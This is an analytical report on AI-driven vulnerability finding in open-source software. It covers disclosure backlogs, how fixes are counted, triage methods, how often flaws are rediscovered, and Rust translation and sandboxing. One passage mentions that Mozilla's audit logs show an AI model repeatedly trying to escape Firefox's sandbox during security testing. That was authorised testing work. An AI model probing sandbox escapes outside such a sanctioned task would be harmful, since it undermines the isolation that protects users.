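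The way people search also affects what they find. VentureBeat reports that in earlier work Anthropic's security researchers concentrated on memory errors because these are the easiest to confirm objectively. A tool can detect a memory error automatically, but recognizing a mistake about who may see a record takes someone who understands the application. If a C project and a project in a memory-safe language have equally many flaws, the C project will produce more confirmed findings when auditors look mainly for flaws that a machine can check.

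DARPA's contest, which included both languages, had different results. Of the 25 real flaws that Zhang and colleagues counted, 15 were in Java projects and 10 in C projects, although the contest used 14 C projects and only 10 Java ones. Nine of the Java flaws were in one project. The sample is too small to show which language has more flaws. But together with the results on planted flaws, these counts suggest that AI helps most where ordinary fuzzing works poorly, which includes much Java code and software that accepts complicated file formats. In C libraries that OSS-Fuzz has tested for years, developers have already fixed many of the flaws that a fuzzer can easily find.

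The contest also suggests checking new code. Of the 22 planted flaws that only the AI systems found, 15 were in challenges where the systems were given a recent change and had to find what was wrong with it. Many of these changes were a few hundred lines long, so the systems had far less to read than in a search of the whole project. The organisers had put a flaw in most of the smaller changes, whereas any given change in a real project may be harmless. Even so, checking changes as they arrive takes little effort and can catch a flaw before any user installs it. It helps less with a component like the text parser, which rarely changes, so an auditor has to search the old code.

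No system found certain planted flaws that required exact calculations with encrypted data, because the models kept getting the arithmetic wrong. Flaws that make a program run forever were also difficult, because they leave few clues about their cause and an easily triggered one can stop a fuzzer from reaching other flaws behind it. A clean result from an AI audit is therefore better evidence about some kinds of flaws than about others.

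### Do heavily audited projects still have serious flaws?

The first scan of curl in May found one low-severity vulnerability, which suggests that years of testing leave fewer flaws to find. Across Anthropic's whole scan, the model reported an average of about six high or critical flaws per project, and the firms' results imply that just under four of those would be confirmed. The comparison is rough, because projects differ greatly in size and a few with many flaws can raise the average, but it supports the idea that a first look at a neglected component will usually find more than another look at curl.

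But a later curl release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most in any single release, after a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that four were of medium severity and 14 were low, and that one had been in the code for 25 years. The high-severity flaw that led curl to bring its next release forward followed in September. So a single AI scan with almost no results did not mean that the code was nearly free of flaws, as different people using different tools and instructions found different flaws.

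Firefox, whose developers have paid security staff, also had many flaws left. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version while testing Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, that was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The systems in the contest also found real flaws in 10 of the 24 projects, although all 24 either already ran on OSS-Fuzz or had been added to it by the organisers.

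Models are also improving quickly, so any audit goes out of date sooner. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, the best models' scores rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). An attacker using a current model could therefore find flaws that an AI audit missed in early 2025.

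Nobody has published a comparison of how many serious flaws the same tool finds for the same money in well-tested and neglected projects. The available evidence suggests that heavily audited projects yield mostly minor flaws, with an occasional serious one. Whether that one is worth the search depends on how much software uses the component. A repeat scan that usually finds little can still be worthwhile for a component as widely used as curl, but probably isn't for one with few users.

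The maintainers may see it differently, because they have to read everything else the scan finds. Stenberg wrote in November that curl might reconsider taking part if the results from OSS Scanner stayed so trivial. Two months earlier, an Anthropic researcher had used the same scanner to find the high-severity flaw.

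## How many reported flaws get fixed?

By 2 November 2026, maintainers had fixed 629 (12%) of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported to them. Maintainers have fixed 23% to 80% of the reports from three smaller programmes, but those programmes did more work on each report and do not all count fixes the same way.

### From candidate finding to upstream fix

Anthropic's public dashboard tracks the findings from its scan of open-source code. It counts a report as acknowledged when the maintainers respond, and as patched when they release a fix, whether or not they responded.

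Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the dashboard's figures for May, so we can see what changed over the following five months:

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 14,947 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 4,476 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | 2,184 |
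| Patched | 97 | 629 | 532 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% | |

The share of reports with a fix doubled, but the number without one rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers responded to 71% of reports, down from 91% in May.

Anthropic has not yet told maintainers about many of the confirmed flaws. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports that the firms had reviewed. Some of the other 4,147 findings are duplicates of flaws that someone had already reported. Anthropic says many others are real flaws it has not had the capacity to report. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic told them about it. The 629 fixes exclude such cases because Anthropic counts only fixes made after it reported the flaw.

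Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace so far. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 findings a day while its models produced about 91 new candidates a day. At that reporting rate, the remaining 33,000 or so candidates would now take more than four years to work through, even if the models found no more. Both estimates are too high if many of the candidates turn out to be wrong or not worth reporting.

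### Why recent reports lower the rate

The 12% figure counts new and old reports equally. Anthropic's public ledger has one entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Garrity's figures show about 2,300 entries marked as reported or fixed in early September and about 5,100 on 2 November. If the ledger was up to date both times, more than half of the reports were at most about two months old, which is within the 90 days maintainers customarily get to fix a flaw.

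Even if all 629 fixes were for the 2,300 older reports, maintainers would have fixed only about 27% of those. The true share is probably lower, because they must have fixed some of the newer ones too. So the large number of recent reports explains part of the low rate, but most of the older reports probably had no fix either.

In May, Anthropic gave this and two other reasons for its low count of fixes. It misses some fixes because maintainers do not always publish an advisory, and it then relies on Claude to notice the change in the code. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

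Anthropic said at the time that a high or critical flaw took two weeks to fix on average. This average can only include flaws that maintainers have already fixed, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Anthropic also reported it just a few weeks into the project, when no fix could have taken very long.

Maintainers seem to fix serious flaws first. By May they had fixed 75 of the 530 findings rated high or critical (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Report quality may explain some of this difference. People had reviewed about two-thirds of the high and critical findings and a tenth of the rest, so maintainers may have found the serious ones easier to act on.

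Organisations fix flaws much faster in code they control. Companies used an Anthropic product to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies working on their own software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a larger number for Anthropic's own systems, though "issues" may include many minor ones. AI can evidently help organisations fix many flaws when they have paid staff and don't need to persuade a volunteer to review each change.

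Open-source maintainers may soon have less time to fix flaws before they are made public. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical flaws in January 2027. Anthropic's current policy is to publish after 90 days, or up to 14 days later if the maintainers are making progress. It doesn't always publish on schedule. In June, Garrity found ten flaws that were still secret after the 90-day limit. But if Anthropic enforces the 30-day limit, more flaws could become public before they have a fix.

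### VulnCheck's dispute over the count

The ledger shows far fewer fixes than the dashboard:

| When VulnCheck checked | Patched, according to the dashboard | Marked as fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| June | 97 | 27 |
| September | 421 | 202 |
| November | 629 | 217 |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity uses the ledger's figures, which show only 15 more fixes between September and November, while Anthropic's models produced nearly 12,000 new candidates. Garrity calls this "damning", but the dashboard shows that maintainers fixed 208 more findings in the same period.

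Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's article with the dashboard and found that VulnCheck had copied the numbers correctly but had made the fix rate look worse by using 217 instead of 629. VulnCheck also divides the fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which gives a rate of 0.6%. That treats every unchecked candidate as a flaw that someone should already have fixed, including the tens of thousands that no maintainer has seen.

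Part of the gap may be due to secrecy. Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a fix before it publishes the details, so that users have time to update. If it marks a finding as fixed only when it publishes the details, the ledger will always be behind the dashboard. The ledger also hides a project's name until Anthropic publishes the details. Garrity could tell that the 202 fixes in September came from 113 projects, which fits this explanation.

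But a 45-day delay can't explain the whole gap. Most of the 421 fixes from early September should have been in the ledger by November, but it listed only 217. Garrity also found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which suggests that the ledger is incomplete. However, some of those records may come from research outside the scan, and a flaw can have a CVE record before it has a fix.

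Anthropic does not seem to have explained the difference. Poireault (2026) asked the company about VulnCheck's criticism but had no answer when the article, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, came out on 11 November. Until someone reconciles the two lists, 629 is the better estimate of the number of fixes, and 217 is a minimum.

VulnCheck has a stronger point about duplicates. The ledger listed 2 duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed findings to maintainers who had asked for them, but the November dashboard shows only 3,225 sent without outside review. Most of the difference is probably duplicates that Anthropic later removed from its totals. Maintainers still had to read those reports to discover that they described the same bug as another report. If we add about 1,700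 of them back to the total, maintainers had fixed 9% of the reports they received.

Garrity also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws (0.5%), and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The share for all CVE records is about 1.4%. But defenders found these flaws first and often had a fix ready before publishing anything, so we would expect fewer attacks even if the flaws were dangerous.

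### Patch the Planet writes fixes too

Patch the Planet, the project that OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits, tries to save maintainers some of this work. Each project it accepts gets a week of an engineer's time. The engineer uses OpenAI's models to look for flaws, checks the results, and writes fixes for the maintainers to review. Its web page gives these totals for 72 codebases:

| Stage | Number | Share of issues |
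|---|---|---|
| Issues found and reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Still waiting for someone to write a fix | 1,376 | 67% |
| Fix written | 679 | 33% |
| Fix waiting for the maintainers | 207 | 10% |
| Fix accepted by the maintainers | 472 | 23% |

Maintainers had accepted 70% of the fixes written, but two-thirds of the issues had no fix, even with professional engineers and OpenAI's models working on them. A week of searching apparently turns up far more problems than one engineer can fix.

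The two rates, 23% and 12%, don't show that sending fixes doubles the number of flaws that get repaired. Patch the Planet works with maintainers who applied for help or agreed to it, while Anthropic contacts many projects that never asked. The 2,055 issues may include ordinary bugs, and Trail of Bits says the changes that maintainers accepted in the first week included new tests, security tools and features. The reports may also differ in age, and Patch the Planet's page has no date. For a fair test, someone would have to send similar reports to similar projects, with fixes in only half of the reports.

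Also in the first week, Trail of Bits privately reported a group of problems in aiohttp, a Python library for web communication, and the maintainers wrote and accepted all eight fixes themselves within hours. A good report can be enough for a team that has time to respond, but a maintainer with no free time may not even be able to review a finished fix.

### A pilot with 99 reports

In a pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe, GitHub and Microsoft tested how much work they could do before a report reaches a maintainer. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. According to the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then reproduced each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix. The manual checks took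 about two days per project.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, or 56%. Only 14 of those fixes had reached an official release, so most users could not yet install the other 41.

Here are these results together with those of a small scanning service that Cornelißen runs himself. He says that it checks every finding and includes evidence of the flaw before it contacts a maintainer:

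| Programme | Projects | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed | Fixes per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scan | 680 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 0.9 |
| Patch the Planet | 72 | 2,055 | 472 | 23% | 6.6 |
| GitHub and Microsoft | 6 | 99 | 55 | 56% | 9.2 |
| Cornelißen's service | 15 | 120 | 96 | 80% | 6.4 |

Anthropic sent each project an average of 7.5 reports, the fewest in the table, so sending too many reports doesn't by itself explain its low fix rate, but a few projects may have received far more than the average. Anthropic also sent 63% of its reports without the outside firms' check, while the other programmes checked all of theirs. Cornelißen believes checking explains his service's fix rate, though he has an interest in saying so.

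The choice of projects probably matters as well. All six projects in the pilot had received support from a GitHub fund for open-source security, so their maintainers may have been unusually well prepared.

The fix rate also depends heavily on what counts as a fix. Anthropic describes a patched finding on its dashboard as one for which maintainers have released a fix, although in the dashboard's glossary it writes only that a patch has "landed". Counting only released fixes lowers the pilot's rate from 56% to 14%, close to Anthropic's 12%. Patch the Planet counts a fix when the maintainers accept it, before any release. Funders of this work should ask for the numbers of both accepted and released fixes, since a fix doesn't protect users until it is released.

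### OSS Scanner sends findings unchecked

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, the free service behind curl's 45 reports, takes the opposite approach to the pilot by sending participating projects the findings as soon as a scan is done, before anyone has reviewed them. When Anthropic launched the service on 8 October, it said its scans had produced over 29,000 candidate flaws and that people had been able to review only about 6,000.

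This shortens the wait between finding a flaw and reporting it, but leaves maintainers to do the checking. It also differs from Anthropic's general policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which Anthropic promises to aim to send human-reviewed reports, with suggested fixes where possible, at a pace maintainers can manage.

Anthropic limits the damage by making the service voluntary, and says it is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of high and critical flaws. The eligibility rules resemble those of OSS-Fuzz, but Anthropic also considers how often a project is updated and its OpenSSF Criticality Score. A rarely updated component like the text parser in the invented case would score poorly on both, but it would be a bad candidate for unchecked reports anyway because it has only one part-time maintainer.

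Curl had fixes for 30 of the 41 real bugs in its November batch by the time Stenberg wrote about them that month. That is a better rate than any programme's except Cornelißen's, even though nobody had checked the reports first. But curl has a team of experienced maintainers, some of them paid, and most of the bugs were minor.

### How extra findings become a backlog

Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Some projects now get hundreds at once.

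Suppose that a project's maintainers can handle 12 reports a month, from the first reading to the finished fix. This is what happens over a year as more reports come in:

| Reports received per month | Handled per month | Share handled | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 15 | 12 | 80% | 36 |
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 96 |
| 40 | 12 | 30% | 336 |

The maintainers in the last row work just as hard as those in the second, but they handle a much smaller share of their reports. Once maintainers reach their limit, every extra report goes into the backlog, so the fix rate can fall even when they are doing as much work as before.

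A single large batch of reports can create a backlog that lasts for years. These maintainers receive 10 reports a month and have time for 12. If they receive 60 extra findings from a scan on one day, they will need 30 months to catch up.

A maintainer in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot said it usually takes 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand one security report, before any work on a fix. At that rate, reading a backlog of 336 reports would take 168 to 336 hours.

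If every report came with an explanation and fix good enough to halve the time it took to handle, the maintainers could handle 24 a month, and a project that received 20 a month would have no backlog. Without such help, 96 reports would be waiting after a year, and a new one would wait eight months if the maintainers handled them in order of arrival. That is far longer than the usual 90 days, so they would have to choose which reports to handle first.

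### Which reports should come first?

Maintainers can start by removing duplicates. Trail of Bits considers this the easiest part to automate because even simple AI tools can compare a new report with open ones well, especially if they check the affected lines of code. Ranking the remaining reports is harder.

Severity scores such as CVSS are the most common way to rank flaws. A score is available as soon as someone has analysed the flaw, and it suits private reports because it doesn't require a record of attacks. But the base score doesn't account for how people use the software, and severity ratings from AI models are often too high.

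The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes new estimates every day. The estimates come from a statistical model trained on past attacks and on information such as whether anyone has published working attack code. EPSS covers only flaws with published CVE records, so it can't help a maintainer who has just received a private report.

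The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and so does VulnCheck. A flaw on either list deserves prompt attention, but absence from both is weaker evidence of safety, because attackers may be using a flaw without anyone having noticed.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed, uses a decision tree in place of a score. People answer a few questions about a flaw, and the answers lead to one of four actions: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle (sooner than the next planned release) or immediate. There are separate trees for those who write fixes and those who install them, because the two groups know different things. This is a much simplified version for the maintainer of a component:

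```
Are attackers already using the flaw?
├── yes: immediate
└── no: Can outsiders reach it in normal use?
    ├── no: defer
    └── yes: Could an attack do serious harm?
        ├── yes: out-of-cycle
        └── no: scheduled
```

To see how much the choice of method can matter, suppose that the text parser has three flaws:

| Flaw | CVSS score | EPSS estimate | Known attacks | Use in the three products |
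|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: may let an attacker run code | 9.8 | None (private report) | No | None of them runs the affected function |
| B: a crafted document crashes the program | 7.5 | None (private report) | No | Patients can upload documents to the clinic |
| C: leaks a small amount of data | 5.3 | High | Yes | The online shop is exposed |

By severity score, the maintainer should fix A first, then B, then C. The decision tree gives the reverse order. C needs an immediate fix because attackers are using it, the fix for B should be released early because B could take the clinic's booking system offline, and A can wait. EPSS and the lists of exploited flaws also put C first, but they don't give the maintainer a basis for choosing between A and B.

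The Apache Software Foundation ordered the reports from its August scans by how people deploy the software, so it would probably put A last too. It had the advantage of threat models written by its project committees, and each finding came with a separately reviewed draft fix. The foundation has not published how many flaws its projects have fixed, so we can't yet tell whether this ordering helps them fix more of the important ones.

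Apache's method would be harder for the text parser's maintainer, who may never have heard of the clinic and may not know whether some other product runs the function that contains flaw A. Heartbleed was in a feature that few people used but many servers had switched on. A cautious maintainer might therefore ask the main projects that depend on the parser how they use it before putting A at the bottom of the list. The maintainer could also remove the function if nobody needs it.

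## Is it better to find flaws one by one or to remove whole classes of them?

Searching for flaws seems to make old code safer, but slowly, and new code brings new flaws. Methods that remove a whole class of flaws can help more with some components, but they usually take more work at the start and leave other kinds of flaw untouched.

### The case against looking for flaws

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first presented in 2004 and published in 2005, questioned whether finding and publishing flaws does any good. When someone publishes a flaw, attackers can use it against everyone who has not yet installed the fix. If the finder stays silent, there may be no attacks at all, because nobody else may ever find the flaw. The danger is that an attacker finds it too, uses it in secret for a while, and then it becomes public anyway. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected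 harm only if

```
p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub
```

where p is the chance that an attacker finds the same flaw, C_priv is the harm from secret attacks, and C_pub is the harm from attacks after publication.

Suppose that for a flaw in the text parser, secret attacks would do 50 units of harm and attacks after publication 100:

| Chance that an attacker finds it | Expected harm if the finder stays silent | Harm if the finder reports it |
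|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 100 |
| 50% | 75 | 100 |
| 80% | 120 | 100 |

Reporting is the better choice above 67%. If users installed fixes so quickly that attacks after publication did only 20 units of harm, that threshold would fall to 29%.

To estimate p, Rescorla asked whether software was running out of flaws. If a program has few flaws, searchers should find them less and less often, and two searchers should often find the same one. He found no significant decline in the rate of discovery for any of four operating system releases. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. On the reading of the data most favourable to searching, flaws had a half-life of about 2.5 years; on the least favourable, the supply was practically endless and p was close to zero.

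Rescorla applied this argument only to the routine publication of new flaws of known kinds. He thought research into new kinds of flaw, automatic discovery and defences against attack might well be worthwhile. He also noted that a company might be able to fix a flaw without revealing it, but open-source projects generally can't, because anyone can read the change.

### Does old code get safer?

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) tested Rescorla's claim on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They traced each flaw to the release that introduced it through the code's history, a more reliable source than the database Rescorla had used.

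People reported 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD between May 1998 and November 2005, and 87 of these were already in the code at the start. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of that period to 28 in the second. According to a statistical model, people were finding one about every 20 days at the beginning and one every 42 days at the end. The model also estimated that they had found about two-thirds of the older flaws by then.

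This was slow progress. Half of the old flaws that people found took at least 2.6 years to find, which is close to Rescorla's most favourable estimate. The decline was also slower than in Ozment's earlier analysis, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). Ozment now tells readers to use the later figures.

Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking, and nobody recorded how many hours searchers spent on OpenBSD. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla and Apache Tomcat the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A count of fixes may therefore reflect the size of the workforce as much as the condition of the code.

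In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of data on Firefox. From 263 flaws in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox, they concluded that both had become safer, but that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

### Why the supply refills

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the flaws in a program as a pool that refills whenever the software changes. In a simple version of this model, developers add 10 flaws to the web framework each year, and searchers find and fix a fifth of those present. The pool settles at 50 flaws, because a fifth of 50 is 10. It would settle at 25 if either searchers fixed two-fifths each year or developers added only five flaws a year, with the other rate unchanged. The text parser hardly ever changes, so its pool shrinks,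 and if searchers fix a fifth of its flaws each year, about half are gone after three years.

Mozilla thinks AI can find all the remaining flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says "the defects are finite" and reports that AI had not found any bug in Firefox that an elite human researcher could not have found.

In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Stenberg suggests checking the age of newly found flaws. If AI tools have found nearly all the old flaws in a project, the ones they find next should be very recent. The release that fixed 18 curl vulnerabilities included a fix for one that was 25 years old, so curl hasn't reached that point. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* predicted close to 50 published curl vulnerabilities for 2026, and the count had reached 81 by November. In his weekly email of 12 June 2026, Stenberg wrote that he expected no slowdown soon. Better tools can find flaws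 that earlier ones missed, so the number of finds can rise while the number of flaws falls, and these counts don't show that curl is getting worse.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides a broader test, using the large US organisations that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The number of vulnerabilities they disclosed more than doubled relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not use the model. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, relative to Chinese firms, although on Rescorla's reasoning the extra disclosures should have led to more attacks.

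But the share fell because the total number of flaws rose, while the number that attackers exploited stayed the same. There is therefore no sign yet that defenders were using up the flaws attackers relied on. However, outside researchers who had worked only on these organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Either the easier flaws had become rarer, or the organisations' own staff were finding them first.

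Mosk's results are mostly about rich companies that fixed flaws as quickly as before, despite the extra work. A volunteer project might not manage that. The data also show when a fix was released, not when users installed it.

### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

Rediscovery is when someone independently finds a flaw that another person has already found. If it is rare, most fixes remove flaws that no attacker would have found. If it is common, each fix is more likely to stop an attack, and unfixed flaws are more dangerous.

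In 2017 two studies tried to measure how often different people find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, used data on more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for flaws that had no public fix. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than a year and a half. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that the dataset is small and may be unusual. The 5.7% also leaves out anyone who found the same flaw and kept quiet, as an attacker would.

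Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and counted how many had been reported by two or more separate parties. Their first version put the share at 15 to 20%, as Naked Security reported. They lowered that estimate after finding that many supposed duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice.

| Source | Software | Rediscovered |
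|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft products, 2002–2004 | just under 8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Various, after one year | 5.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | All in the study | 12.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android | 21.9% |

The rates are not strictly comparable because Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people were searching for flaws at once, while Ablon and Bogart followed flaws that someone was keeping secret.

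AI seems to have raised the rate at which different people find the same flaw. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. The false reports are all different. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, describes independent groups with AI tools reporting the same flaw before the first report was public.

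Maintainers fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, which also suggests that different people find the same flaws independently. Garrity expects more such cases as Anthropic's unreported findings age. Eighteen is a small number compared with the 2,736 entries then in the ledger, but Anthropic had published the details of only some of those entries. Some of the 18 may not be rediscoveries, because a maintainer can also remove a flaw by accident while changing the code.

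*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten models, none of them at the frontier, could find 95 flaws that AI had already discovered. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and all ten together found at least 84. Three inexpensive models, with four attempts each, together found 70 for $66, while the best model found its 65 for $128. Attackers therefore don't need the strongest model to find many of the same flaws. A single scan can also miss flaws that the next one finds, since one attempt caught on average only 68% of what the same model found in four.

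Other evidence is less alarming. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), the best of three public models found only two of six flaws, even after being told which file to search. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that finding a known flaw in a test is easier than finding flaws in a large codebase without guidance, because the test has already narrowed the search.

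If p is a third, then by Rescorla's formula it is still better not to report the flaw in the first version of the example, where the threshold is 67%, but better to report it in the second, where users update quickly and the threshold is 29%. Duplicate reports probably understate p, though, because they come only from people who told the maintainer, usually within a few weeks, while an attacker can keep searching for years.

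### Writing code in memory-safe languages

A high rate of rediscovery makes each fix more valuable, but defenders still have to find every serious flaw before an attacker does. For memory errors, they can avoid this search by using a memory-safe language such as Rust. Rust's compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory, and runtime checks stop a program before it reads or writes outside the proper area of memory.

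Such checks would have stopped Heartbleed from leaking passwords and keys. They would not have prevented Log4Shell, because Log4j was already written in Java, which is memory-safe. They also would not have kept the backdoor out of xz-utils.

Android, Google's phone operating system, provides the best figures. Google (2025) reports that memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, compared with a usual industry share of 70%. The number of memory vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google estimates that Android's Rust code has a thousand times fewer memory vulnerabilities for its size than its C and C++ code. Developers also undo Rust changes a quarter as often as C and C++ changes, and spend 25% less time reviewing the Rust ones.

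The thousandfold difference may shrink, because people have searched the C and C++ code for much longer. But even a hundredfold difference would be a large gain, and the drop in the total does not depend on the thousandfold estimate.

Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in Rust and leaving most of the old code alone. That makes sense if old code gets safer as people fix it and new code adds new flaws. The same approach would do little for the text parser, which gets hardly any new code. Someone would have to translate the parser instead, and Android's figures provide little evidence of how well that works.

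### Can AI translate old code?

In 2024 DARPA, which ran the AI Cyber Challenge, announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). The programme supports tools that combine language models with other ways of analysing programs, and DARPA's aim is for them to produce code as good as a skilled Rust programmer's. Older automatic translators tend to copy the structure of the C code and mark much of the result "unsafe", which permits operations the compiler can't check, so the translated program keeps many of its old risks.

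In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published a larger plan called "The Great Refactor". It proposes a dedicated organisation with about $100 million to secure 100 million lines of important open-source code by 2030, mostly by having AI translate it into Rust. That budget, about a dollar a line, would pay for a programmer who costs $100 an hour to spend 36 seconds on each line, so the plan depends on AI and automatic tests doing nearly all of the translation and checking.

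Early results came from small programs. In *Syzygy* (2024), Shetty, Jain and colleagues used language models to translate a compression library of about 3,000 lines into safe Rust. By February 2026, Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird web browser project, had used AI coding tools to translate part of the browser's C++ code into about 25,000 lines of Rust in around two weeks. Kling directed the work closely and required the new code to give exactly the same output as the old. This is much faster than translating by hand, but neither case shows how many security flaws the translation removed or added.

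There are three main objections to translating a component that already works.

Translating a program into Rust can introduce new logic errors, which Rust's memory safety does not prevent. In October 2025, a new version of Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, replaced some basic tools with Rust versions written by people. The new `date` command ignored one of its options, so some machines stopped checking for updates automatically and went without security fixes until someone noticed.

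Old code also contains knowledge that nobody has written down. An odd-looking line in a parser may have been added 12 years ago to handle one customer's broken documents. If no test covers that case, a translation to Rust may drop the line and still pass every test. The maintainer remembers why the line is there but may not know Rust well enough to notice that it is missing, so the rewrite could leave the project without anyone who fully understands its code.

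Someone then has to review the result. Suppose the parser has 10,000 lines and its maintainer can check 200 lines an hour. The review takes 50 hours, which is all the time this maintainer has for security in two and a half months. Google's shorter review times are not much of a guide here, because they concern ordinary changes by developers who already use Rust. Automatic tests can't replace the review, since many bad AI-written fixes passed such tests in the study of DARPA's contest.

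These objections are weaker for some components than for others. A parser is one of the better candidates for rewriting because it should always give the same result for the same document. A fuzzer can send millions of documents to the old and new versions and report any difference. Comparing versions of a web framework is much harder, because its behaviour depends on databases, settings and other people's code. The new parser also needs to work in existing programs without changes to them, or many users will keep the C version for years.

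### Isolation and safer designs

Firefox isolates web pages in a sandbox, a process with few permissions, so an attacker who takes over that process still needs a way out.

Researchers had sent Mozilla several reports of ways to escape the browser's sandbox by changing shared default objects in its more privileged part. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the developers made these objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing the flaws one by one. When they later read the logs of their AI audits, they found many failed attempts by the model to escape this way. Mozilla doesn't say how many, and this is a single project, but it is unusually direct evidence that one design change can replace many separate fixes, including fixes for flaws nobody has found.

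Vulnerability counts do not always reflect this kind of benefit. Ozment and Schechter point out that OpenBSD added safeguards that make memory errors harder to exploit. These safeguards made the system safer without reducing the number of reported flaws.

Products can isolate a single library too. Since 2021, Firefox has confined several of the libraries it includes, among them libexpat, which ranked first in the 2015 census. The team behind the clinic's booking system could do the same with the text parser. A crafted document might still crash the parser, but an attacker who took it over could not read patients' records. The parser's maintainer would not have to do any work, which helps greatly when that person has no time. But the online shop and the payroll program stay exposed until their own developers isolate the parser, and passing data in and out of an isolated component can slow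 a program. Some money is now available for work on safer designs, including part of a $35 million fund from Anthropic, according to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

### Continuous fuzzing and release security

Continuous fuzzing also finds flaws one by one, but each new version takes little work to test once the harness exists, so it suits C and C++ components that change often. Its results tend to level off as it runs out of flaws it can reach, and *High-Quality Chaos* mentions a suggestion that the results of AI audits will level off too.

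Neither fuzzing nor translation does much for a tiny package with a huge number of dependents, where the bigger worry is the maintainer's account. Requiring a physical security key to log in and a second person to approve each release makes more sense there. Those steps might not stop an insider like the xz attacker, so reproducible releases are also worth having.

### Which method suits which component?

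No study has compared these methods on similar components for the same money, so the choice rests mainly on what each method can and can't remove:

| Feature of the component | Method it favours | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
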